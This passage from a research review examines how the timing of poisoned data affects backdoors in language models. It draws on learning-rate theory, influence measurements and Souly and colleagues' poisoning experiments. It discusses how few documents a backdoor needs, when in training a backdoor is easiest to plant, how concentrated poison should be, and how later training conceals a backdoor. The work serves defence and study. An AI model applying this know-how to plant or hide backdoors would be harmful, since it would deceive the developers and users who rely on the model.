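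| Inserted text | What the test required | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Exact sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical copies | Paraphrased sentence | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical copies | Combining several sentences | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Exact sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Paraphrased sentence | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
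| Paraphrases | Combining several sentences | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

With identical copies, forgetting was slowest at the last checkpoint. The learning rate was also lower there, so the team trained from all three checkpoints again at the same constant rate. Forgetting was then no longer slower at the last checkpoint, and the immediate rise was still no larger at later stages. This suggests that the stage of training has little effect on how easily a model learns a new fact, and that late facts last longer because the learning rate is lower after the model learns them.

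Identical copies produced a bigger initial gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level after 2,000 steps. Chang and colleagues infer that gains accumulate only if a fact recurs before the model has lost the gain from the previous exposure. If the same were true of poison, spreading it thinly over a long training run would make it much weaker. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes, which suggests that simple backdoors are less fragile than this rule would imply.

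### The training re-evaluation curve

These experiments suggested that retention improves late in training, but they covered few schedules. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, varied the schedules systematically. Their method is to take a finished model and run it over its own training batches in the original order. The result is the training re-evaluation curve:

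L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is the batch used at step t, θ_T is the set of final weights and L is the loss. Shuffled batches are equally difficult on average, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them all equally well. A dip marks batches that it retained better.

Bergsma and colleagues studied 600 curves showing a fully trained model's loss on each batch of its training data, using models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. The loss was generally high for early batches and lowest for batches from later in training. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the loss rose again for the last batches. In another schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of training. The model retained batches from before the drop best, although the ordinary training loss, measured on each new batch as training proceeded, kept falling afterward. The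 ordinary loss fell because the model was getting better at predicting text in general, so it is a poor guide to how much the model retains from each new batch.

A third schedule repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. Batches seen when the rate was zero had no effect, while those seen at the peaks did, though less so early in the run. A model therefore retains a text best if it learns the text with reasonably large steps and few large steps follow. Both conditions usually hold late in training but before the very end.

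When training settings matched, a model with 3.3 billion weights produced a curve with nearly the same shape as that of a model with 111 million, despite a thousandfold difference in computing power. Changing the learning rate, batch size or weight decay moved the dip in regular ways, and a formula based on these settings predicts the curve's shape before training starts. The dip was shallower when models trained on more text relative to their size, so the position of data in training probably matters less for small models trained for a very long time.

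Bergsma and colleagues then tested whether developers could use the curve to decide where to put useful data. They trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, a tenth of which came from a mix rich in computer code. For each schedule, they trained ten models, placing the code-rich block in a different tenth of training each time. Under all three schedules, the finished model predicted new code best when the block was at the lowest part of the curve. This also worked better than spreading the code evenly through training.

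With the learning-rate schedule that declined to zero, the low point fell within the final tenth of training but before the last steps. A continued-pretraining experiment controlled the timing of data more precisely. The researchers started from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens, added 18 billion more, and put 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy data either halfway through or at the end. Placing the data halfway through gave better results at all three learning rates, though the differences were small.

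The width of the dip depends on the training recipe. In another group's published experiment, high-quality data worked best when it filled the last 40 percent of training, and Bergsma and colleagues' method predicted a correspondingly wide dip. The open model OLMo 2 13B was trained with such data in the last 5.7 percent, and the method predicted a much narrower dip. A defender who audited the last tenth of the training data would cover the whole dip for OLMo 2 13B but only a quarter of it in the other experiment.

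### Llama 3 and the last three steps

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment with annealing, the stage in which the learning rate falls to zero. Meta annealed two models on practice questions from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8k and MATH. The model with 8 billion weights improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8k and 6.4 percent on MATH, while the model with 405 billion weights hardly improved. Meta concluded that the larger model already reasoned well enough to do without specialized examples. Another possible explanation is that the examples came too late in training for the larger model to learn much from them.

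Bergsma and colleagues propose that the 405B model barely trained on the data used in its final annealing. The learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens in each batch, the model took about three steps, all of them tiny. The re-evaluation curve would predict that the model retained almost none of this data.

Their explanation assumes that the mathematics experiment followed the same short schedule. The experiment must have been a separate run, because Meta kept benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for its released models. To judge datasets, Meta also annealed a half-trained 8B model over 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text as in the short schedule. If the smaller model in the mathematics experiment trained on the practice questions for anywhere near that long, the comparison between the two models is weak evidence about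 their reasoning. Both explanations could also be partly right, and annealing the 405B model for longer at a higher learning rate would help distinguish them.

A poisoned document in those last three steps would probably have had just as little effect. Late poison also failed under a falling learning rate in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Keeping a text and being shaped by it

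In another measurement, the very first data had a large influence, which seems to contradict the re-evaluation curves. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimated how the finished model's loss on unseen text would change if one example had been missing from one training step. Retraining a language model for every example would be impractical, so they used an approximation, which they checked against actual retraining of a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

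In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the influence of training data was briefly very high at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually toward the end. In a test of this pattern, selecting better data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout training. Selecting it only during the first few percent of training produced about half the full gain.

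The estimates exaggerate the importance of data from the start and end of training because Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate. This makes examples comparable but removes the effect of the small steps taken during warmup and at the end of the schedule. That may be why their curve lacks the late drop in retention that Bergsma and colleagues later found. The method also treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent, although language models are normally trained with Adam. The data-selection experiment is stronger evidence for the early effect because it compares actual training runs.

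The findings on early data are compatible because Bergsma and colleagues measure how well the final model predicts a batch it has seen, while Wang and colleagues measure how much an example improves prediction of other text. The first batches can influence everything the model learns afterwards even if it retains almost nothing of them. An experiment with GPT-2 illustrates the difference between the two measures. The researchers looked for the training passages that most influenced the model's prediction of a text about a military video game. The training data included an exact copy of that text, but it appeared in the low-influence stretch of training, and after one pass through the data a passage about the history of war ranked above it. The copy ranked first after the second and third passes.

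Wang and colleagues' analysis also suggests why some data influences a model for longer than other data from the same point in training. An example loses influence fastest when similar examples follow, because they would have taught the model much the same thing. Clean text rarely resembles an attacker's trigger, so a backdoor should fade more slowly than an ordinary fact. But the invented facts in Chang and colleagues' experiment also had no close counterparts in later data and still faded, so rarity may slow forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

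Abilities differ in when training helps them most, so the division is not simply between texts and abilities. The model predicted code most accurately when the code came at the point in training where it retained data best. Practice with piles of symbols helped most at the start, before the model had learned any language. This may be because later text displaces knowledge of a subject but builds on a general way of keeping track of things. Data about safety could behave in either way.

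A planted backdoor depends on the model retaining a specific association, so measurements of how well models retain individual texts are the better guide to this risk. They suggest that models are most vulnerable to backdoors late in training, while the learning rate is still substantial. Widespread defects in early data could instead do harm by changing what the model learns from later data. That harm would also be harder to detect. A developer can measure retention by running a finished model on its old training batches, but the benefit that Shinnick and colleagues found from abstract data appeared only after fine-tuning on the right kind of question, and only in comparison with a model that had never seen that data.

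## Mathematical models of why timing matters

Early data can affect everything a network learns afterwards, but a language model retains individual texts best when they appear fairly late in training. Mathematical models of training usually reproduce only one of these effects, because each simplifies training differently. Each model's assumptions show which kinds of poisoning it might describe.

### Competition in deep linear networks

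A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another, with nothing in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently because its layers multiply each other. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) found critical periods in these networks at a constant learning rate. So neither a falling learning rate nor the units that sometimes get stuck in ordinary networks can be the only cause of critical periods.

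Their first model has two separate paths from input to output, like two eyes, and the output is the sum of both. With suitable starting weights, the task splits into independent features. Let S be the strength that a feature should have in the output, and K_A and K_B the amounts that paths A and B contribute. If the D layers of a path are equally strong, the equations for path A reduce to

dK_A/dt = D · K_A^(2−2/D) · (S − K_A − K_B)

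in suitable units of time, and path B follows the same rule with K_B in front. The last factor is the remaining error, which the two paths share. The factor before it makes a path's growth depend on the strength it already has.

Both paths start weak, so learning is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off as the error vanishes. The paths finish learning strong features first. If something blocks path B from the start, K_B stays constant while K_A grows. When the block ends, B can learn again, but A has already removed part of the error, and B grows more slowly because it is weaker. If A has learned the feature completely, no error remains and B never learns it. A block that begins after both paths have learned the feature has no effect, because with no error left, B would not have changed.

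Adding layers to each path increases the advantage of the path that is already stronger. Suppose a feature has S = 10, and A has reached 1 when the block ends while B is still at 0.01. With one layer per path, growth does not depend on a path's current strength, so the paths share the remainder equally and B ends at about 4.5. With two layers, growth is proportional to strength, so A stays 100 times as strong and B ends at about 0.1. With four layers, B barely grows, ending at 0.0115.

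Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a network with four layers in each path and blocking path B for 150 epochs. When they blocked B at the start, path A learned every feature. A block in the middle of training affected only the four weakest features, which neither path had learned yet, and a late block had almost no effect. In another run, they blocked B early and permanently removed one feature from A. Path B later learned that feature and no other. In an older animal experiment, an eye deprived of sight early in life took over only for the part of the good eye that the researcher had damaged.

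The early block determined which path carried a feature, but the network's overall output still became correct in all these runs. To study accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues used a second problem, in which a network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. This is possible if the table combines only a few underlying patterns. The researchers first trained the network on a table with ten patterns, then on the final table, which had five.

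Three-layer networks that switched early from the first table to the second filled in the second one well. Those that switched late did not, even after 30,000 further epochs. A deep network that starts from small weights learns the strongest patterns first and tends to settle on a solution with few patterns. A network trained for a long time on the first table, however, had already learned many. It could fit the 2,000 known entries of the second table without discarding the surplus patterns, which made its answers for the other 8,000 entries less accurate. Training first on a table with only two patterns did no harm. Switching late did not harm one-layer networks either, but only because they cannot infer missing entries at all.

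With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the early table did no lasting damage, because there was enough good data to determine the answer from any starting point. Clean text may likewise repair the damage from a general defect in a language model's early data. A backdoor is more like a missing entry, because text without the trigger doesn't determine the right response to the trigger. By this analogy, an early backdoor could last a long time. But Kleinman and colleagues changed the whole task during the early phase, rather than a few examples, and their equations omit weight decay, which shrinks old weights regardless of the data.

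### Final weights as an average of past updates

Weight decay is central to the model that Bergsma and colleagues use to predict their training re-evaluation curves. Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that includes it. The rule is

θᵢ = (1 − ηᵢλ)θᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at step i after Adam has smoothed and rescaled it, ηᵢ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Writing xᵢ for −gᵢ/λ turns this into

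θᵢ = (1 − ηᵢλ)θᵢ₋₁ + ηᵢλxᵢ

so the new weights are an average of the old weights and the latest update, in the proportions 1 − ηᵢλ and ηᵢλ. Every later step j then multiplies the share of update i by 1 − ηⱼλ. In the final weights, that share is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ (1 − ηⱼλ)

If ηλ were 0.1 throughout training, the last update would make up 10 percent of the final weights, the one before it 9 percent and the one before that 8.1 percent. In real training each update's share is tiny, but there are many more updates.

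In this formula, a higher learning rate when the model sees a batch increases that batch's share, while higher rates afterwards reduce it. To see how these effects combine, suppose the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, without warmup, as t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The timescale τ = 1/(η_max·λ·T), where T is the number of steps, describes how long updates persist in the average. With a timescale of 0.2, an update's share would shrink to 37 percent of its initial value over a fifth of training at the peak rate, about as fast as in the largest K2-Horizon model.

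Because each ηⱼλ is small, the product is close to exp(−Σηⱼλ), with the sum running over the later steps. On a graph of the learning rate, this sum is the area of the triangle that remains to the right of t, which gives (1−t)²/2τ. Therefore

c(t) ∝ (1−t) · exp(−(1−t)²/2τ)

The first factor is larger for early updates, because the learning rate is higher then, and the second is larger for late updates, because they have less time to fade. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1−t)² = τ, so for τ = 0.2 an update's contribution peaks at t = 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. The first tenth of training contributes about 5 percent of the final weights, and the last tenth 2.5 percent.

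This would make early data more influential than the measured curves suggest. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the difference to drift. An update corrects the model's errors on a batch given all the other weights at that moment. As those weights change, the old correction fits the batch less well, even if it is still present in the average. They allow for this with a factor that grows during training, and predict the normalized loss on each batch as

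1 − √c(t) · tᵐ

where m is larger when drift is stronger. Taking m = 1 as an illustration moves the peak of √c·t to about 0.75:

| Point in training (t) | c relative to its peak | √c·t relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The two measures differ most for early data. Drift reduces the value at t = 0.1 from almost half of the peak to a tenth of it. Both measures are well below the peak in the last 1 percent of training.

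Other learning rate schedules move the peak of c. At a constant learning rate, c is proportional to exp(−(1−t)/τ), which rises until the last step. With τ = 0.2, an update from t = 0.1 has about 1 percent of the weight of the final one. Without weight decay, earlier updates don't shrink, so c follows the learning rate and any forgetting must come from drift.

Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million weights to estimate how m depends on the timescale and on the amount of text per weight. Their predictions matched the shape of the curves measured in models of up to 3.3 billion weights, with correlations of about 0.98. They also compared two 3.9-billion-weight models trained with the same data and settings, one starting from random weights and the other from a checkpoint that had already seen 900 billion tokens. The values of c were identical, but the curves differed as expected from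 the drift factor.

All of this describes ordinary text, and Bergsma and colleagues did not test the formula on backdoors. Clean text rarely uses the weights that respond to a trigger, so drift might affect a backdoor less than it affects an ordinary passage. In that case m would be smaller, and the most vulnerable point under this schedule would be closer to 0.55 than to 0.75.

### How damage grows with the share of poison

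Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, model poison explicitly. They studied how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training data is poisoned. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, over a clean model trained in the same way:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1

Halder and colleagues prove that Δ grows with ε² for small ε if the loss depends smoothly on ε and curves upward in every direction around its minimum. Under these conditions, a little poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near the minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. In their own language models, however, the damage was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a was not a whole number, so at least one of the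 assumptions must fail in practice.

The explanation starts from a regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The chance that an example exceeds size u falls as u^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is small. The learning procedure clips every example at a cutoff L. A higher cutoff preserves more of the clean signal but also gives each poisoned example more influence. Each example affects only one weight, which makes the problem solvable.

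The result depends on how many examples there are per weight. If there are few, most weights receive no poison, but where a poisoned example does land, there is little clean data to outweigh it. It shifts that weight by an amount proportional to L, and the average squared error is proportional to εL². If there are many examples per weight, every weight receives a diluted dose of εL, and the squared error is proportional to ε²L². Choosing the best cutoff in each case gives two different laws:

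| | Few examples per weight | Many examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, leaving out constants | L^(−q) + εL² | (L^(−(q−1)) + εL)² |
| Damage at the best cutoff | ε^(q/(q+2)) | ε^(2−2/q) |

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Removing 99 percent of the poison would then reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the regression problem reproduced both exponents. The first case is more fragile unless q is below about 1.24, in which case the second is.

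Backdoors resemble the first case, since a trigger's features appear almost only in poisoned documents and clean text can't dilute them. This would fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of documents needed for a backdoor barely changes with model size. The comparison is limited, though, because Halder and colleagues measured damage on clean text, which a successful backdoor leaves almost unchanged, and used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

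Training time enters when they apply the theory to language models. Close to a late checkpoint, they treat training as descent into a fixed valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. After further training for a time T, the model has settled in directions whose curvature is well above 1/T and has hardly moved in flatter ones, so T acts like the cutoff L. A small push from poison can eventually move the weights a long way in a flat direction. Longer training on poisoned data therefore gives the poison more leverage. Leaving out most constants, the added loss is

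εgT^(−δ) + εgT^γ + εT^(γ−β) + ε²T^(2γ)

where δ and γ are positive and β is larger than γ. The first term comes from poison that the model absorbed before the checkpoint, and it fades. The second comes from poison absorbed since then, and it grows. In both, g measures how far the solution that training approaches is from the best one for the test text. The third term reflects what the model has not yet learned from clean data, and the fourth is the effect of the new poison alone. With γ = 1/2, which Halder and colleagues treat as a neutral choice, training four times as long doubles the distance that poison moves the weights.

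The first term is the most relevant to the timing of an attack. If the poison stopped at the checkpoint, the new contributions would disappear and the old one would shrink slowly, as a power of T. With δ = 1/2, halving the damage would take four times as much training, and quartering it would take sixteen times as much.

To check the theory, the team trained language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion weights. The poison was either random gibberish or a switch from English to French. The fitted exponent a changed during training, and at the end of the planned runs it was higher in larger models. In a model with 168 million weights, the team also found the many nearly flat directions that the theory requires.

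The evidence linking the theory to these runs is weaker than the regression results. Halder and colleagues assign their smaller models to a regime in which g is large and a falls from 1 toward 0 during training, and their larger models to one in which a rises from 1 toward 2β/(β+γ). Both limits assume that training lasts longer when the share of poison is smaller, but the experiments compared different shares after the same amount of training. With training length fixed, a sum of positive terms in ε and ε² can only give an exponent between 1 and 2, so values below 1 in the small models need another explanation. Halder and colleagues present the mechanism as plausible, with several assumptions still untested. They also scattered the poison at random through training, so the runs show how damage changes with training time but not how it depends on when the poison arrives.

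### Noise near the end of training

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, do model when bad data arrives, although their bad data is noisy and not malicious. They too analyze a regression problem. The correct answers in the training data contain random errors, which are larger in low-quality data. At a constant learning rate η, the final error is approximately

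T^(−s) + η ∫₀ᵀ M(T−t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt, with M(u) = (u+1)^(−k)

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The first term is what the model has yet to learn. In the second term, σ²(t) is the size of the random errors in the data used at time t, b(t) is the batch size, and M is the fraction of the errors' effect that remains after a time u. The exponent k is between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, errors that arrive 99 time units before the end count a thousandth as much as errors at the end.

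With a constant batch size, a developer should therefore save the cleanest data for last. The order stops mattering if the batch size grows in proportion to √(M(T−t)). A larger batch averages out more noise at each step but uses more of the limited clean data. The benefit of using a clean example at time t is proportional to M(T−t)/b(t)², which this schedule keeps constant. For k = 1.5, the last batch must be about 32 times as large as the batch 99 time units earlier.

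Increasing the batch size has nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so this condition resembles the result for AdamW, where smaller steps offset the advantage of data arriving late. Zhu and colleagues also optimized batch size and data order together. They found that if noise is the main obstacle (s > k − 1), many orders are equally good, provided the batch size adapts to data quality. If the main obstacle is the amount left to learn (s < k − 1), they found that clean data should come last.

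They turned this into a midtraining recipe that reduces the batch size when the cleaner data begins, keeps it low for a while and then raises it. In a model with 15 billion weights, the recipe achieved an average benchmark score of 51.46, compared with 49.76 for a warmup–stable–decay schedule. These experiments varied the batch and learning-rate schedules but not the timing of noisy data, so they do not directly test whether language models remember late noise best. The recipe could also make midtraining poison more potent, because each document has eight times as much weight in its step when the batch size is 512 instead of 4,096.

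Random noise is an imperfect model of poison because random errors partly cancel, while an attacker's documents all push in the same direction. Clean data in this regression also would not correct an error tied to a feature that appears only with the trigger. Similarly, the fading term in Halder and colleagues' theory shrinks only in directions that affect the loss on clean data.

### Influence that peaks or changes sign

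The regression and averaging models treat learning as gradual. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead assume that networks learn in stages, with fairly abrupt transitions between different solutions. They imagine a large collection of networks, weighted by how well each fits the training data, and define the influence of example i on example j as

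influence(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓ is the loss on an example and Cov is the covariance across the collection. If networks that do well on i also tend to do well on j, the influence is negative, meaning that more training on i lowers the loss on j.

During a transition, the collection contains networks of an old kind U and a new kind V, in proportions π_U and π_V. The covariance then has two parts:

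Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each kind + π_U π_V (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V)(μⱼ,U − μⱼ,V)

Here μ is the average loss on an example among networks of one kind. The product π_U π_V is 0.25 when the two kinds are equally common, but only about 0.01 when one of them makes up 1 percent. The second part can therefore peak sharply in the middle of a transition, especially for examples on which the two kinds differ most. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the second part has the opposite sign, and an example that used to help can start to do harm.

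Lee and colleagues tested this in a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Like Kleinman and colleagues' networks, it learned the strongest distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" improved the network's predictions for "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but worsened them once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. When the researchers removed an example only briefly, the loss changed most if the removal coincided with the predicted peak in that example's influence.

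Induction is a language model's ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. In the Pythia models, the influence of such patterns on each other began to rise around training step 128 and peaked near step 30,000 of 143,000. Opening and closing brackets at first helped the model predict each other, then interfered with each other as the model learned to tell them apart. In a smaller language model, extra induction examples sped up learning much more when they were added as the skill began to form than when they were added earlier.

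These results fit LeDoux's suggestion that each feature has its own critical period, and poison that relies on a particular ability could have one too. But the language-model experiments measured an example's influence at a given moment or how quickly a skill appeared, and neither shows how much of the effect remains at the end of training. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their equations describe an idealized statistical learner, not the step-by-step procedure that trains real networks.

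### Where the models conflict

The last steps of training count most in Zhu and colleagues' theory and for almost nothing in the AdamW example, mainly because the two use different schedules. Zhu and colleagues assume a constant learning rate, and at a constant rate the AdamW weights also rise until the end of training. In both models, late data has less of an advantage once the steps shrink or the batches grow.

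The peaks Lee and colleagues found are also compatible with Bergsma and colleagues' smooth curves. Those curves average over whole batches of mixed text, so a burst of influence among brackets or repeated patterns would barely show.

According to the AdamW formula, the direct contribution of an early update fades, whereas in the two-path network an early advantage is permanent. Both can be true because every update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Suppose that path A has become the dominant path for a feature and weight decay then shrinks it slightly. A small error reappears, and because the stronger path grows faster in a deep network, A corrects most of it. The early updates gradually disappear from the average, but later updates keep rebuilding the structure that the early ones created.

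Training on clean data can rebuild a structure in a model only if the data uses that structure. Ordinary text constantly uses a model's basic features, so training on it could keep rebuilding a defect in how those features formed. Ordinary text that lacks a backdoor's trigger would neither rebuild the backdoor nor directly correct it. A backdoor from early in training would then fade through weight decay and changes to the weights it shares with ordinary abilities, which is consistent with the slow decline that Souly and colleagues observed. None of the mathematical models gives the rate at which it would fade.

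The averaging model and the stagewise account predict different best times to plant a backdoor. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the averaging model puts the best time in the second half of training, but before the last steps, whatever the backdoor does. In the stagewise account, the best time depends on the backdoor's behavior, so a backdoor that relies on copying a pattern and one that relies on following instructions should have different best times even under the same learning rate schedule.

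## Experiments that vary when poison arrives

The theories of training disagree about when a model is most vulnerable to a backdoor. A more direct way to find out is to train the same model on the same poison at different points in training and compare the results. Few researchers have done this with language models, partly because pretraining is expensive. Souly and colleagues provide the fullest evidence. They mainly varied the amount of poison but also ran several smaller tests of its timing.

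### How many documents a backdoor needs

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

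The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tested it by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the output, which is high when the words are close to random. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised it by more than 200 by the end of training, while the attack failed with 100.

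The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If success had depended on the poisoned share, the largest models should have been far harder to poison. Souly and colleagues conclude that a backdoor requires a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. Halder and colleagues found that general damage, by contrast, grows with the poisoned share of the data. A few hundred documents can therefore plant a hidden behavior in a model even when they make up too little of its training data to noticeably affect its overall quality.

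Anthropic, which took part in the study, published curves of the backdoor's strength over training in these runs, and they give some evidence about timing. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to appear after 20 to 25 percent of training in all four model sizes. With 250, the two largest models showed almost no sign of it until 55 or 60 percent. Because the documents arrived half as often in the 250-document runs, the backdoor appeared in both cases after the model had seen somewhat more than 100 of them. A hundred or so documents from the first quarter of training were about as effective as a similar number spread over the first half.

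This is surprising because the poisoned documents were so far apart. When the 13-billion-weight model was trained with 250 of them, one arrived about every billion tokens. If the backdoor had faded between exposures, as Chang and colleagues' invented facts did, these gaps should have weakened it. Yet the 600-million-weight model acquired the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, even though they were four times as far apart in the longest run as in the shortest. Either the model forgot very little between poisoned documents, or it became easier to poison as training went on, which offset the forgetting.

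Every run mixed early and late poison, so none shows which documents made the attack succeed. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents in the first tenth of pretraining and none afterwards might have ended up clean. Anthropic also cautions that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for models with more than 13 billion weights, or for more complex behaviors such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier research had found harder to plant than gibberish.

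### The same poison at three checkpoints

To isolate timing, Souly and colleagues took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step training run and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. The backdoor was the switch from English to German. All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after about four batches. The checkpoint from step 142,000 had already trained on four times as much clean text as the one from step 35,000, but this did not make it harder to poison.

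Pythia's learning rate falls during training, which could have hidden or imitated an effect of timing. The researchers therefore trained all three copies at the same low rate, which the original schedule reaches at step 142,000. They then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original rate. Roughly the same number of batches was enough, although the results at step 35,000 were noisier. On this evidence, the model takes up poison about equally well from the end of the first quarter of pretraining to the last steps.

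The test was coarse. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four batches contained 4,096 poisoned examples with no clean examples between them. A model might learn a backdoor from that much poison at any stage, even if its sensitivity to a few hundred scattered documents varied by stage.

The earliest checkpoint also came about 24 percent of the way through training, so the test cannot rule out an earlier critical period. In one of Fukase and colleagues' image networks, the critical period ended after 12 percent of training. Wang and colleagues' estimates for a smaller Pythia model showed a brief burst of influence at the very start. Both would have ended long before step 35,000. The runs with 500 scattered documents do cover this early stretch. The backdoor had begun to appear by a quarter of the way through training, which shows that a model can learn from poison that arrives this early. The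 runs don't show whether the same documents would have had more or less effect a little later.

The comparison also measures only uptake. To compare retention, the researchers would have had to train all three poisoned copies on clean text to the end of the schedule, which means another 108,000 steps for the earliest copy.

### Fading, concentration and concealment

Souly and colleagues measured retention over shorter periods. When they poisoned the step-142,000 checkpoint and then trained it on clean text for the rest of its schedule, the attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, as Chang and colleagues had found for invented facts. If this pattern held for longer, a backdoor planted at step 35,000 might survive the rest of pretraining in weakened form. But this extrapolates a hundredfold beyond what they measured, and the learning rate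 would be higher for most of that time, which probably speeds up forgetting.

In another test, the researchers tried three arrangements of the poison, starting from step 71,000 each time. They poisoned the model until the attack success rate was close to 100 percent, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate declined slowly in every case, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three arrangements, so they draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. All three had looked equally successful when the poisoning stopped, so a high success rate at that point is a poor predictor of how much of the backdoor will remain.

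The arrangements differed in how concentrated the poison was, and the researchers also tested how concentration affected how readily the model learned the poisoned behavior. They poisoned 10, 25 or 50 percent of the sequences in a batch and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The interval between poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned sequences needed to reach a given success rate, but denser batches required more of them.

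Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the behavior. For example, 5,120 poisoned sequences are spread over ten batches at a density of 50 percent and over fifty at 10 percent, so the lower density produces five times as many poisoned updates. An attacker who put all the poison into a short sensitive window would therefore waste some of it. But an outsider could hardly reach the densities at which this happens, because a few hundred documents in a shuffled corpus would rarely share a batch.

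Souly and colleagues also see an advantage in poisoning early, because later clean training makes a backdoor more precise and so harder to detect. But the backdoor regained its precision within the last thousand steps, less than 1 percent of pretraining. Any poison followed by a short stretch of clean training would be concealed equally well, so poisoning at the beginning of pretraining should hide a backdoor no better than poisoning in the middle.

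### Poison first, last or mixed in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat many times with the data in different orders. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, on ordinary instructions and harmful requests. The examples taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, the data included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger.

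When the researchers shuffled everything together, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They fitted the attack success rate with the formula

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the whole dataset. According to this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact form is not reliable, because many other functions would fit the same range of data. But fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages gave a similar picture. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the model passed 80 percent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

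The researchers then moved the poisoned examples and the matching refusals into a single block at the start or end of the Llama run, with a constant learning rate. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start but failed at the end, where 100 or more worked very well. If forgetting were the only factor, poisoning at the start should have been less effective, because the model still had to go through all the ordinary fine-tuning afterward.

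The interpretation of this result depends on when the researchers measured success. They infer that ordinary fine-tuning made it impossible to plant the backdoor with 20 examples, but did not completely remove one that 20 examples had already planted. This inference makes sense only if they measured success after the whole run, because a test immediately after the first block could not show whether the backdoor survived later training. Yet in their plot captions, they describe poison at the beginning as "mostly ineffective". Both descriptions could be right if early poison, even in large amounts, usually left a weak backdoor. After about 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was near zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

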